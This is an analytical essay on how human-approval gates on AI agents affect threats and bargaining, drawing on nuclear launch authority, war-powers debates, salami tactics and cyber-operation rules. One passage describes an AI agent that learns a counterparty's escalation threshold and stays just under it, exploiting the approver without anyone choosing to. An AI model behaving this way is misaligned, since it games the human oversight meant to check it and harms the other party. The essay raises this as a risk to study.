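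The principal could also make refusal expensive. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models two bargainers who announce demands and, if the demands clash, each decide whether to stick to theirs or back down. Backing down carries an extra cost that grows with the amount conceded, and this cost makes a demand believable. The courier could create such a cost by promising its other customers credits worth 3 in total whenever it lets an offender stay connected. Refusing the agent's request would then cost 3, while disconnecting the ordinary retailer would cost 2. The courier would also find it hard to talk hundreds of customers out of their credits on a Saturday night, so the arrangement has some of the resistance to renegotiation that an AI agent lacks.

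Neither change helps if the approver's superiors can reverse the decision. If the retailer's sales director can ring the courier's chief executive and get the connection restored, the chief executive is the real approver, and the retailer will base its estimate of *a* on him. A more willing approver is also a weaker check. The head of the network may approve too readily when the surge is actually a fault, particularly if the company will owe credits for every refusal. The principal's threat becomes more believable, but the principal loses some of the caution the gate was meant to provide.

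### Gating first use while leaving retaliation free

A principal could instead require approval only when its side would be the first to escalate, and let the agent answer attacks without approval. Americans have debated a rule of this kind for nuclear weapons, whose use the president alone can order. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) held the first hearing on this authority by either chamber's foreign relations committee since 1976. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told senators he didn't know what would happen if he questioned the legality of an order and the president insisted.

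Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, proposed requiring two certifications for a first-use order. The defence secretary would certify that the order really came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Neither step would apply under enemy attack, so a president could retaliate as quickly as now. Betts and Waxman developed the idea in *The President and the Bomb* (2018).

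An opponent can reason in the same way about the proposal, which restrains a principal, and the courier's gate, which restrains an agent. Suppose an adversary thinks the president would order first use in some situation with a probability of 0.2, and that the officials would certify 80% of such orders. Requiring certification lowers the credibility of the threat from 0.2 to 0.16, and no gate could lower it by more than the original 0.2.

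Betts and Waxman also argue that certification would help a president whose order was justified. At present, officers might refuse a first-use order because they doubt its authenticity or object to it morally. Suppose they would refuse one order in five without certification and none with it, while the officials would decline to certify one in ten. Certification would then raise the chance that an order goes through from 80% to 90%. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows that a gate can make a threat more credible if it removes the doubts of the people who must carry it out. The same might be true of an AI agent that tends to hesitate over harsh actions unless a person has confirmed them.

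The main objection is that any added step weakens deterrence. Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, argues that delay or a failure to authorize an order would make adversaries doubt that the United States would fight for its interests. Most of her criticism concerns a requirement for approval by Congress, but she thinks that requiring approval from even two officials would add ill-advised delays. She would prefer the officials to discuss possible scenarios with Congress in peacetime. *The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply to Betts and Waxman, defends the existing system on the grounds that it has helped to deter nuclear use for more than seventy years.

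The objection is weak when applied to the threat to retaliate, which the proposal doesn't change. It is stronger when applied to US threats to use nuclear weapons first, for example to stop a conventional invasion of an ally. American and NATO strategy has always kept that option open, but adversaries already have more reason to doubt these threats than any others. The seventy-year record can't settle the question, because first use never needed certification in that period. Many other nuclear states give a civilian defence chief or the head of the general staff an important role in authorizing use, according to War on the Rocks. The details are often unclear, but some governments evidently think they can deter adversaries without giving one person sole authority.

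A harder problem is deciding what counts as retaliation. *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, a law-journal article, includes in retaliation a response to a chemical or biological attack, or to a conventional attack massive enough to threaten the country's existence. A bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced uses a different test. According to the text in Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World*, a nuclear strike counts as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have first confirmed a nuclear strike on the United States, its territories or its allies. First use would require a declaration of war that expressly authorizes it. So even to retaliate, the president would need both officials to confirm the attack before responding without Congress.

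Without such confirmation, a false alarm could open the gate. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* warns that a president with only minutes to decide might "retaliate" against an attack that had not happened. Pre-emption raises a similar difficulty. Betts and Waxman accept that extra steps could cause trouble for a president who wanted to strike an enemy about to launch. The Los Angeles Times' *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026) would allow an exception for a truly imminent attack, but a president could then avoid the check by claiming that one was imminent.

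The war with Iran revived the debate in 2026. In May, Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the war had increased the risk of unwise nuclear use. By November, more than 200 organisations had urged Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*). The Markey–Lieu bill, reintroduced in January 2025, had not received a committee hearing when Common Dreams published *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*. Another bill, the Nuclear First-Strike Security Act, would require additional certification in certain situations, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes?*

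Even a law might not settle the question. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that the administration has denied that Congress has the authority to limit its power over defence. If adversaries expect a president to ignore a certification rule, the rule will do little to weaken his threats, but it will also do little to restrain him.

If the courier let its agent retaliate without approval, the agent could disconnect any customer that had broken its limit, and would need approval only for harsh action against customers that had not. This would restore the threat against the retailer, but the manager would no longer review the cases in which the agent is most likely to be wrong, such as a software fault or stolen credentials. Before letting the agent disconnect the retailer in retaliation, the courier would need another way to confirm the breach, such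 as checking its own query counts and whether the retailer's credentials were still secure.

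## When needing approval strengthens a party

A reluctant approver weakens a threat because the opponent expects the approver to refuse after the provocation. Suppose instead that the courier's agent needs approval before it issues a threat, that the customer can see whether it got approval, and that nobody reconsiders afterwards. The operations manager then screens the threats, and customers have more reason to believe the ones she approves.

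Suppose the courier means 40% of the threats its agent proposes, and the other 60% are bluffs it would drop if the customer ignored them. The manager knows the accounts fairly well and approves 90% of the genuine threats but only 20% of the bluffs. Out of 100 proposals, she approves 36 genuine threats and 12 bluffs, so an approved threat has a 36 / 48 = 75% chance of being genuine. She refuses the other 52, of which only 4 were genuine, so a customer who learns of a refusal puts the chance that the threat was genuine at 4 / 52, or about 8%.

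Approval helps a party whose threats wouldn't be credible enough without it. The filter leaves the average chance that the courier is resolute at 40% (0.48 × 0.75 + 0.52 × 0.077 = 0.4), but that chance is 75% for approved threats and 7.7% for refused ones. The retailer in the running game, with 4 to gain and 6 to lose, holds back at 40%, so all 100 unfiltered threats would have worked and the filter blocks 52 of them. A customer with 9 to gain needs 60%, so it would ignore all 100 unfiltered threats but take the 48 approved ones seriously.

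### What an opposition party reveals

*Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (Schultz, 1998) applies similar reasoning to governments. In its model, a government and an opposition party each declare publicly whether they support using force, and a rival state draws conclusions from both declarations. Voters later judge the parties by the results.

The rival can learn from the opposition because the opposition wants to win the next election. *Politically Motivated Opposition to War*, by Levy and Mabe, explains that the model assumes the opposition knows as much as the government about how a war would go. The opposition backs the threat if it expects a popular victory, to share the credit, and objects if it expects a failure, to benefit from voters' anger later. Its support confirms that a threat is genuine, while the prospect of its dissent discourages the government from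 bluffing. The rival therefore misjudges the government less often, and war becomes less likely.

A competing theory predicts that democracies make weaker threats, because elections and legislatures make war politically risky for their leaders. Both theories can explain why democracies rarely fight each other. Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, identified the target's reaction as a point on which they disagree. Targets should resist democratic leaders more than autocrats if democratic politics mostly constrains those leaders, and less if it mostly reveals information.

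Schultz studied 1,654 disputes between 1816 and 1980 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, and checked whether the target responded with military action. The probability of a military response was almost 25% lower when a democracy had started the dispute. That is about the same as the effect of the initiator being a major power instead of a minor one. However, the result was statistically significant only when he left out disputes during the two world wars.

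The test has a serious weakness, because a target that takes no military action hasn't necessarily given in. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, found that the data sets most often used for such studies contain few threats of any kind, including few successful ones by democracies, and don't properly measure whether threats worked. When they used Militarized Compellent Threats, a newer data set designed for testing how well coercive threats work, they found that democracies' threats succeeded no more often than those of other states.

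This is the more direct test of whether threats work, and it leaves Schultz's mechanism plausible but poorly supported. Potter and Baum offer one reason an average across all democracies might hide an effect. Studying disputes over 35 years, they found that voters learn of foreign policy blunders only where a country has both a robust opposition and effective, widespread media. Elsewhere, leaders can abandon a threat with little fear of punishment.

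The comparison with an authorization gate is also limited because the opposition in Schultz's model can object to a war but can't prevent it. Levy and Mabe argue that an opposition with a good chance of preventing a war might try to stop even one it expected the country to win, since victory would strengthen the government. Their example is István Tisza, Hungary's prime minister, who initially opposed a war against Serbia in July 1914, partly because annexing territory would have brought more Slavs into Austria-Hungary and weakened Hungarian influence. He agreed once Austria promised to annex nothing. *Opposition Politics and International Crises* (Shea, Teo and Levy 2014) formalizes this argument in a model that drops the assumption that the opposition can't prevent war.

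An approver's decision conveys less information when the approver has private motives. Suppose the courier's sales director holds the veto and refuses half of the genuine threats to protect his bonus, while passing 20% of the bluffs. Now 62.5% of approved threats are genuine, compared with 29% of refused ones. The customer with 9 to gain still takes approved threats seriously, but only just.

An approver who agrees to nearly everything is no better. If the manager approved 90% of genuine threats and 80% of bluffs, her approval would raise the customer's estimate that a threat was genuine only from 40% to 43%. Parliamentary approval can also become less informative. According to *The unintended consequences of parliamentary involvement* (2018), votes on deployments to Afghanistan encouraged the major parties to collude in limiting debate, even as public opposition grew. An enemy could have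 learned little about public support for the war from those votes.

### Congress and the Syria decision of 2013

An American president can threaten war without asking anyone, but may need Congress's approval to carry out the threat. *The Power to Threaten War* (Waxman, 2014) describes opposing views on how this affects the threat. When Congress debated limits on the president's war powers in the early 1970s, the legal scholar Eugene Rostow warned that serious restrictions would prevent presidents from making credible threats. Richard Nixon objected that if a president's authority to fight ran out after sixty days, adversaries could simply expect the Americans to leave.

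Other scholars reply that a threat is most believable when Congress has formally approved it, and they often cite Dwight Eisenhower. During the Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s, he asked for and soon received standing authority to use force, because he thought it would strengthen American threats to protect Taiwan from China. China could see this pre-authorization before deciding whether to attack. Waxman adds that the resolution might have impressed Chinese leaders less if they had realised that members of Congress were approving it under pressure, to send a signal. The same caveat applies to any approver.

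Barack Obama asked Congress much later in the crisis. In 2012 he had called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a "red line". After a sarin attack on Syrian civilians in August 2013, he announced that he intended to strike Bashar al-Assad's government and believed he could do so without Congress's approval, but would ask for it first. In Waxman's view, Obama seems to have misjudged how reluctant Congress was. Within days he put off the strike to pursue a Russian proposal for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and neither chamber held a full vote.

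The request for approval could not have screened the threat, because Obama had made the threat a year earlier. By the time Congress became involved, its role was closer to that of the operations manager who decides after the provocation, and its reluctance made a strike look less likely. Syria still agreed to surrender its declared stockpile. Perhaps even a modest chance of American strikes was enough, or perhaps Russia pressed Syria to agree in order to keep the United States out. Obama also claimed that he could act alone, so a refusal would not necessarily have ended the threat. The case therefore gives little support to either side of the argument.

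Presidents often have reasons to claim that they don't need Congress's approval. *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict*, a law-journal article, notes that a threat's credibility depends partly on whether others think the leader has legal authority to carry it out. This encourages government lawyers to assert broad powers to act without Congress. A president may thus gain credibility by seeking approval or by insisting that he doesn't need it, although insisting on this makes seeking approval less informative.

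Advocates of a strike had argued that backing down would teach dictators to ignore American threats. *Credibility and War Powers*, a law-review essay, reviews historical research that casts doubt on this. Daryl Press, a political scientist, read thousands of pages of archival documents and found that leaders in past crises judged threats by the other side's current power and interests, and hardly mentioned its record. Between 1958 and 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the Western allies to leave West Berlin and let them pass. American and British leaders still took his threats more seriously over time, because the Soviet nuclear arsenal was growing.

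These findings weaken the case for striking merely to protect a reputation. They do less to weaken the case for approval as a signal, because a vote shows the opponent how much support the president has now. But if leaders look mainly at power and interests, a vote may not change their minds much. Waxman acknowledges that there is little good historical evidence on how foreign leaders interpret manoeuvres in Congress.

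Since Harry Truman entered the Korean War in 1950 without asking Congress, no president has begun another full-scale war without its formal authorization, although presidents have almost always ordered smaller operations alone. In *War and Responsibility*, Hulme (2025) argues that this is because a president who acts alone takes most of the blame if things go badly, a risk that grows with casualties. On this account, an opponent threatened with full-scale war should watch closely for a vote in Congress, but an opponent threatened only with an air strike shouldn't be reassured if there is no vote.

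### Do parliamentary vetoes keep countries out of wars?

Many democracies require parliament to approve military deployments, so researchers can check whether countries with this veto fight less. *Bringing Democracy Back In* (Dieterich, Hummel and Marschall, 2015) examined European participation in the 2003 Iraq War and found that countries whose parliaments had strong war powers were significantly less involved militarily. *Is there a parliamentary peace?* (Wagner, 2018) used a broader sample of 25 to 35 countries in each of five missions, from Kosovo to the campaign against Islamic State, and found only modest evidence that a veto reduces participation. Wagner concluded that alliance politics can override the domestic constraint when a mission becomes a test of loyalty to allies.

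The difference between the two results may simply reflect the Iraq War's unpopularity. A veto can matter only when the government wants to fight and parliament doesn't, and that disagreement was unusually likely over Iraq. Even so, the British and Danish parliaments endorsed deployments that most people in those countries opposed.

Peters and Wagner's *External Threat and Democratic Institutions* found that whether a country has a parliamentary veto depends on its security environment and its democratic institutions, and that countries influenced by Britain's tradition of royal control over war usually lack one. A country with few enemies might have both a veto and little reason to fight, without the first causing the second. A war can also lead a country to adopt a veto. Spain sent troops to Iraq and introduced its veto in 2005 in response to that war's failure, although the paper found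 no general tendency for failed missions to produce vetoes.

Counting lost votes wouldn't solve the problem, because a government that expects to lose may never ask. Most of these missions were also interventions that the country could have stayed out of, so they are weak evidence of whether a parliament would refuse to answer an attack. For the courier, an approver's formal power to refuse is probably a poor guide to how often it will refuse. An opponent who counts on the veto may overlook the approver's other commitments, such as alliances or, in a firm, promises to other customers.

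### Gates on concessions

Agents also need approval to make concessions. Walmart's agents negotiate with suppliers within set limits, and Singapore's framework lets users cap an agent's spending. Needing this kind of approval can get a party a better deal.

Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a government can gain bargaining power when a law fixes what its negotiators may accept and the legislature clearly won't meet in time to change it. The other side then has to work within that limit or go without an agreement. Political scientists call the general claim that domestic constraints can be an advantage in international negotiations the Schelling conjecture.

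Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game in which negotiators bargain with each other and each must also win approval at home. Putnam called the agreements that a side's approvers would ratify its *win-set*. A deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap. A smaller win-set can improve a side's terms, since the other side must offer more to get anything ratified, but it also makes an overlap less likely.

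Suppose the courier and the retailer could save 10 between them by linking their warehouse systems, and must agree how to divide the savings. Assume they would split them equally if there were no constraints. Now suppose the courier's agent needs its finance director's approval, and she rejects any deal that gives the courier less than 6. If the retailer knows this and would rather have 4 than nothing, the courier can get 6. If the retailer's finance director also insists on 6, there is no deal, because the two sides need 12 and have only 10. A deal is possible only if the two minimums add up to no more than 10.

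| | Retailer's agent has no gate | Retailer's approver rejects less than 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Courier's agent has no gate** | Courier 5, retailer 5 | Courier 4, retailer 6 |
| **Courier's approver rejects less than 6** | Courier 6, retailer 4 | No deal |

Each firm benefits from an approval gate only if the other has none. If both add gates without telling each other, neither can give way, like two drivers in a game of chicken who have both thrown away their steering wheels.

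The finance director must also be willing to lose the deal. If she privately prefers 5 to nothing, a patient retailer will offer 5 and wait for her to approve it. Her refusal becomes believable if, say, her board has forbidden anything below 6 or other partners would demand the same terms. Claims about an approver are also easy to fake. Car salespeople have long told buyers that the manager won't go any lower, and an AI agent can say the same whether or not it has a manager to ask.

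Later bargaining models identified further limits. Keisuke Iida's *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (1993) added uncertainty about what the approvers would accept. In the example, both agents might think the finance director's minimum is 5 and agree on 5.5 for the courier, and she might then reject the deal. Putnam called it *involuntary defection* when a negotiator agrees to a deal in good faith but can't get it ratified.

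Even a small risk of no deal can cancel the advantage. If the retailer walks away from a demand for 6 with probability q, the courier expects 6(1 − q). This beats the 5 it would get without a gate only if q is below 1/6, or about 17%.

Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff's *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations* (1997) models trade talks in which a legislature must ratify the result. A more protectionist legislature helps the executive only if their preferences are fairly close. Otherwise, the executive may get an agreement it likes less, or none. Jongryn Mo's *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining* (1995) studies a veto held by an agent with interests of its own. Such a veto may also leave the party worse off. For example, a finance director who cares only about this quarter's cash might reject a deal worth 7 to the courier because the savings start next year.

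In most of this early work, only one negotiator needed approval. Ahmer Tarar's *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (2001) analysed the case in which both do. One side's advantage then depends on how tight the other's constraint is. This case will matter more for AI agents if firms on both sides of a negotiation adopt similar spending limits.

### Agents that need approval for both

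Whether an approval requirement helps a party depends largely on which of its agent's actions must wait for approval. If the agent needs approval to disconnect the retailer, the retailer stays connected until the request is approved, so a slow or stubborn approver protects the opponent. If the agent needs approval to lower a price, the same approver keeps the price where it is, which protects the principal as long as the principal can wait for a deal.

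Guidance on agents tends to put payments and the removal of access in the same high-risk tier, so many agents probably need approval for both without anyone having thought about the combination. Opponents can expect such an agent to be slow to punish and hard to bargain with, which gives them a reason to take what they want without negotiating.

In the warehouse example, suppose both finance directors insist on 6, so the talks fail and the retailer gets nothing from them. If the retailer thinks the operations manager would approve disconnection only 30% of the time, overusing the tracking service is worth 1 on average, as before, so it does that instead. At 60%, it would expect to lose by overuse, so it accepts the failed talks. If only the courier had insisted on 6, the retailer would have got 4 from an agreement, more than it could expect from overuse in either case. Requiring approval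 for concessions is therefore most dangerous when it blocks a deal and requiring approval for escalation has already made the alternative safe enough for the opponent to try.

The same agent also struggles to end a dispute. If the retailer offers to stop in return for a discount, the agent can neither grant the discount nor carry out the threat until somebody answers its request for approval. The party that benefits from the current situation has no reason to hurry. That party is the retailer while the extra queries are getting through, and the courier if the agent has already throttled them, which it can do without approval.

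## The threshold: provocations too small to win approval

The courier's agent can throttle traffic without approval, so the retailer faces some penalty for its extra queries even if the operations manager never approves a disconnection. Whether that penalty deters the retailer depends on the size of the provocation. That size is fixed in the running example, but in practice the retailer can choose how far to exceed its limit.

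Two limits on the courier's side affect that decision. The gate's threshold limits what the agent can do to the retailer without approval. The manager who gives approval also has her own standard for how serious a provocation must be before she agrees to a harsher action. The two are easy to confuse because both can be called a "threshold". The gate's threshold is probably written in a policy document as a list of actions, while the manager's standard may exist only in her head.

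A firm can also change the gate's threshold without changing how readily the manager approves a disconnection. Suppose the agent wrongly throttles a hospital's traffic, and the board lowers the threshold so that throttling needs approval too. Hospitals are safer, but a retailer that wants to overuse the service also benefits, because the agent can no longer throttle its traffic without approval.

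### The unprotected range

Suppose the agent's responses that need no approval can lower the retailer's payoff by at most 3, and the manager approves disconnection only for provocations worth 7 or more to the retailer. In the running game, disconnection turned a gain of 4 into a loss of 6, so it lowers the retailer's payoff by 10. A provocation worth x then gives the retailer a net gain of x − 3 if x is below 7 and x − 10 otherwise.

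| Value of the provocation to the retailer | Courier's response | Retailer's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Throttling | −1 |
| 3 | Throttling | 0 |
| 5 | Throttling | +2 |
| 6.9 | Throttling | +3.9 |
| 7 | Disconnection | −3 |
| 9 | Disconnection | −1 |

Every provocation worth more than 3 and less than 7 pays. This is the *unprotected range*: provocations too large for ungated responses to deter and too small to win approval for a stronger one. The retailer does best just under 7, where it nets almost 4. (A provocation worth more than 10 would pay despite disconnection, but assume for now that the retailer has no use for so many queries.)

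If ungated responses impose a loss of c on the challenger and the approver agrees once a provocation is worth A, provocations worth between c and A are profitable but too small to win approval. The challenger's best net gain is just under A − c, or just under 4 when A = 7 and c = 3. The range vanishes if the manager agrees as soon as a provocation is worth more than 3, even though the agent still has to ask her every time. It also vanishes if ungated responses can impose a loss of 7 on the retailer. If the board bans ungated throttling and leaves the agent with a complaint that imposes a loss of only 1, the range widens to between 1 and 7, and the best provocation nets almost 6.

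The manager in this example would approve disconnection for any serious provocation, and the retailer knows this, so it never commits one. The courier's records might therefore show that she has never refused a request, and the board could easily conclude that the approval requirement does the firm no harm.

The example assumes that the manager can tell what a provocation is worth to the retailer, but she is more likely to judge it by the harm to the courier. The range is then widest for provocations that gain the retailer a lot and harm the courier little, such as extra queries at three in the morning, though these are also the ones the courier has least reason to worry about.

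### Salami tactics

A challenger can also divide a large provocation into smaller ones. This is usually called *salami tactics*, a term that dates back at least to the late 1940s. According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever larger parts of their party, like slices of salami.

Suppose the retailer wants extra capacity worth 9 before the holiday. If it takes everything in one weekend, the courier disconnects it, leaving it with a net loss of 1. If it takes 4.5 on each of two weekends, it is throttled twice and nets 3. If it takes 3 on each of three weekends, it nets nothing. Responses that need no approval therefore limit how many small steps a challenger can profitably split a provocation into, provided the agent notices and answers every step.

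In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argued that commitments between states can be tested in small steps because nobody can define them in full detail. He compared this to a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Similarly, no country goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. "There is some threshold below which the commitment is just not operative", Schelling wrote, and even that threshold is usually unclear.

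A challenger can therefore probe by stopping a convoy or flying over a border. If it meets resistance, it calls the incident an accident; otherwise it carries on and treats the incident as a precedent. Each provocation the defender tolerates may also raise the approver's standard for approving a response to the next, an effect the arithmetic above leaves out. A manager who compares each week's traffic with the week before might see nothing alarming in a rise of 10%. After twelve weeks of such growth, the retailer would be sending more than three times its permitted queries, as many as in the surge that began the dispute.

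Salami tactics can fail if the challenger misjudges how much the other side will tolerate. Schelling thought the Soviet Union made this mistake in Cuba before the missile crisis of 1962, and that the Korean War may have begun as an incident its planners hoped was too small to provoke an American response.

He also suggested that a defender who can't honour every commitment in detail might benefit from a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable. Suppose the manager approves disconnection with probability r for provocations worth less than 7. The retailer's expected net gain from a provocation worth x is then x − 3 − 7r, since it loses 7 more from disconnection than from throttling. A provocation worth 4 stops being profitable once r reaches 1/7 (about 14%), but one worth 6 requires 3/7 (about 43%). An occasional harsh response therefore works best against small provocations, which are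 also the most likely to be honest mistakes. The courier's other customers might leave a supplier that cuts people off unpredictably.

### Contracts sized to avoid a rule

Public procurement offers good evidence that people who know of a limit settle just below it. Many governments give officials more freedom to choose a supplier when a contract is worth less than a fixed amount. Researchers count the contracts in each narrow band of value. If officials ignored the limit, the count would change smoothly across bands. An excess of contracts just below the limit, known as *bunching*, suggests that officials have adjusted the contracts' values.

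Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that let public bodies preselect potential contractors below newly defined limits. They found bunching just below the limits in construction and services, and to a lesser degree in goods. Because the limits were new, the pattern is harder to attribute to an old habit, such as a preference for particular budget figures. VoxEU's *Procurement manipulation* lists studies of similar behaviour in Hungary and the United States.

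Officials can get under a limit by reducing the value of a contract or by dividing it into several smaller ones. *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement* (Ivars and Olave Cruz, 2025) distinguishes the two using data from Colombia, and finds substantial manipulation around the threshold there, which took both forms. The retailer does much the same when it keeps a surge just under 7 or spreads it over two weekends.

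Bunching below a threshold doesn't prove harmful intent. VoxEU notes that Italy regulates procurement unusually strictly and gets rather poor results, so officials who avoid the rules may sometimes make better purchases, though they also have more opportunity for abuse. Similarly, a retailer might stay below the manager's standard to avoid a quarrel.

These officials were avoiding a rule on their own purchases, and they faced no opponent who might retaliate. They also knew the exact legal limit. A retailer that has to guess the manager's standard would probably leave a margin, so its provocations would cluster less tightly.

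### AI agents with a known limit

Spending limits on purchasing agents resemble the procurement rules more closely. Suppose a firm's agent can spend up to 500 on office supplies without approval, and a supplier that normally charges 430 learns of this. The supplier could quote 499 and hope the agent accepts, since a quote of 501 would go to a person who might call another supplier. Needing approval for concessions can strengthen a buyer, but here it protects the firm only from prices above 500. Below that, the firm depends on how well its agent bargains.

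An AI agent on the other side might find such a limit without anyone telling it to look. Reid and colleagues point out that agents can try different strategies and adapt to the results. If the retailer tells its agent to get as many queries through as possible, the agent may send more each day until the courier responds with something more severe than throttling, and then settle just below that level. The agent would be exploiting the operations manager without anyone at the retailer having decided to do so. Reid and colleagues also expect misaligned incentives to cause new failures when several organisations' agents share an environment that none of them controls.

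That is a reason to expect the behaviour, but it doesn't show how often it happens. An experiment could measure this by having the same selling agents deal with buying agents that have different spending limits. If the sellers charged buyers with higher limits more for identical goods, they would be exploiting the limits.

### Conflict short of war

States face a version of the unprotected range in what strategists call the *grey zone* between peace and open war. It includes cyberattacks, election interference and the use of soldiers whose government denies sending them. The political scientists Gannon, Gartzke, Lindsay and Schram, writing with colleagues for E-International Relations, give two explanations for these actions. A challenger may choose limited methods because they are the most efficient, in which case deterrence has failed. Or it may prefer to act more aggressively but hold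 back for fear of a larger war, in which case deterrence has partly worked.

The retailer's case illustrates the second explanation. Suppose the retailer could use extra queries worth up to 9. If throttling were the only possible response, it would take all 9 and net 6. The gated threat of disconnection makes it stop just under 7 and net almost 4. The threat prevents the largest provocations but still leaves the retailer a profit that it wouldn't have if the agent could disconnect customers for anything worth more than 3.

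The two explanations predict different reactions to a stronger threat. If the manager's standard fell from 7 to 5, a retailer that was holding back would drop to just under 5, while one that had chosen a modest surge because it needed no more would not change it. Gannon and colleagues looked for the same difference in 82 Russian interventions between 1994 and 2018, and found that Russia intervened less intensely against members of NATO.

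They illustrate this with three countries. Estonia had been in NATO for three years when Russia launched cyberattacks on it in 2007, which Estonian police dealt with. Georgia had only a loose promise of future membership in 2008, when Russia openly sent in massed conventional forces. They place Russia's intervention in Ukraine from 2014 between the two, because Ukraine lies on NATO's edge but had no formal guarantee. They argue that Russia would have used more force in Ukraine than in Georgia if it had acted only on what it wanted, since Crimea has a Black Sea naval port.

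The pattern supports the second explanation but doesn't prove it. NATO didn't choose its members at random, and Russia may have been less willing to fight over the countries that joined. The ranking of Georgia above Ukraine is also debatable, since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and did not annex any part of Georgia in 2008.

Other analysts see mostly failure. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that success in the grey zone is emboldening Russia and making an attack on the Baltic states more likely. *Europe's Next Catastrophe Will Be No Accident*, published by the American think tank CEPA, argues that Russia works through criminals and other deniable intermediaries because the lack of a "smoking gun" slows decisions and divides the allies. In the model, doubt about who is responsible raises A, because an approver with weak evidence will act only on a more serious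 provocation.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a threat can limit the violence of each act without limiting the number of acts. A challenger that goes unpunished for small acts may also later revise its view of where the limit lies.

### Approval for American cyber operations

The United States has changed its approval rules for offensive cyber operations more than once since 2012, when Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20). The directive set out a process for planning and carrying out operations, and gave other agencies a large say in that process. John Bolton, who became Donald Trump's national security adviser in 2018, wrote that he had found decisions "frozen solid".

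In 2018 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). A Pentagon lawyer quoted in CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* said it allowed the delegation of "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations. American forces used these powers that year to cut off internet access at a Russian troll farm known for spreading disinformation around the 2016 election.

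The memorandum is classified, and accounts differ on how much authority it gave the Pentagon. According to The National Interest's *More Oversight Won’t Slow Down America’s Fight Against Ransomware*, the memorandum let the defence secretary act without authorization from the president or other agencies. Sean Plankey, who worked on cyber policy in Trump's White House, told CyberScoop (*State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops*) that the memorandum gave the Pentagon no unilateral authority and that believing otherwise was a common mistake.

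The State Department thought NSPM-13 neglected diplomacy, human rights and the private infrastructure abroad that operations often pass through. After months of argument, a revision went to Joe Biden for review in November 2022. It required the Pentagon to send the White House details of its plans well in advance and gave other agencies a formal way to dispute an operation, but it let the Pentagon keep key parts of its delegated powers.

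Nextgov's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025) reported that Trump's second administration also planned to re-examine NSPM-13. The administration's cyber strategy came out in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) says that each of its six pillars mirrors earlier policy.

In August 2026, Trump signed a further memorandum that lets vetted companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal organisations. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) presents private technology firms as a critical offensive advantage. But every operation needs written approval from two directors, one chosen by the attorney general and one by the homeland security secretary. The directors may not approve anything likely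 to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs*.

A company in this programme therefore needs approval for every response, and the limits on what its approvers can authorise are public. Criminals still can't assume that the worst they will face is a response within those limits, because the American government has other ways to reach them. Similarly, the retailer can't assume that disconnection is the worst it will face if the courier can also sue.

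Supporters of delegation say it deters attacks. Mike Gallagher, then a Republican congressman, called fast operations an essential deterrent against Russia, according to WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher urges President to preserve National Security Policy Memorandum 13*. An unnamed source told CyberScoop that quick action had helped blunt Russian cyber operations in Ukraine. If true, this would show that delegation helps American forces stop attacks already under way. Deterrence would require Russia to attempt fewer or milder attacks because it expected a response, and neither claim comes with evidence of that. Such evidence would be hard to get because the rule was classified, so adversaries had to guess at it, and because the change affected the speed of operations as well as who approved them.

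### Narrowing the unprotected range

The courier could narrow the range by letting its agent do more without approval. Schelling describes a kind of pressure that would suit an agent. In June 1945, French troops were occupying part of northern Italy and threatened to treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. Harry Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops left. This worked, and the pressure grew with time without giving the French a single moment at which to fight back. The courier's agent could similarly tighten its throttling for every hour that the overuse continued.

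The agent could instead charge the retailer for provocations. If the contract let it bill the retailer 1.1 for every 1 of value the retailer took, no provocation would be profitable and the manager wouldn't need to be involved. The courier could also refund a mistaken bill. But the price is hard to set. If the extra queries are worth twice the fee to the retailer in the week before a holiday, it will pay the fee and keep sending them.

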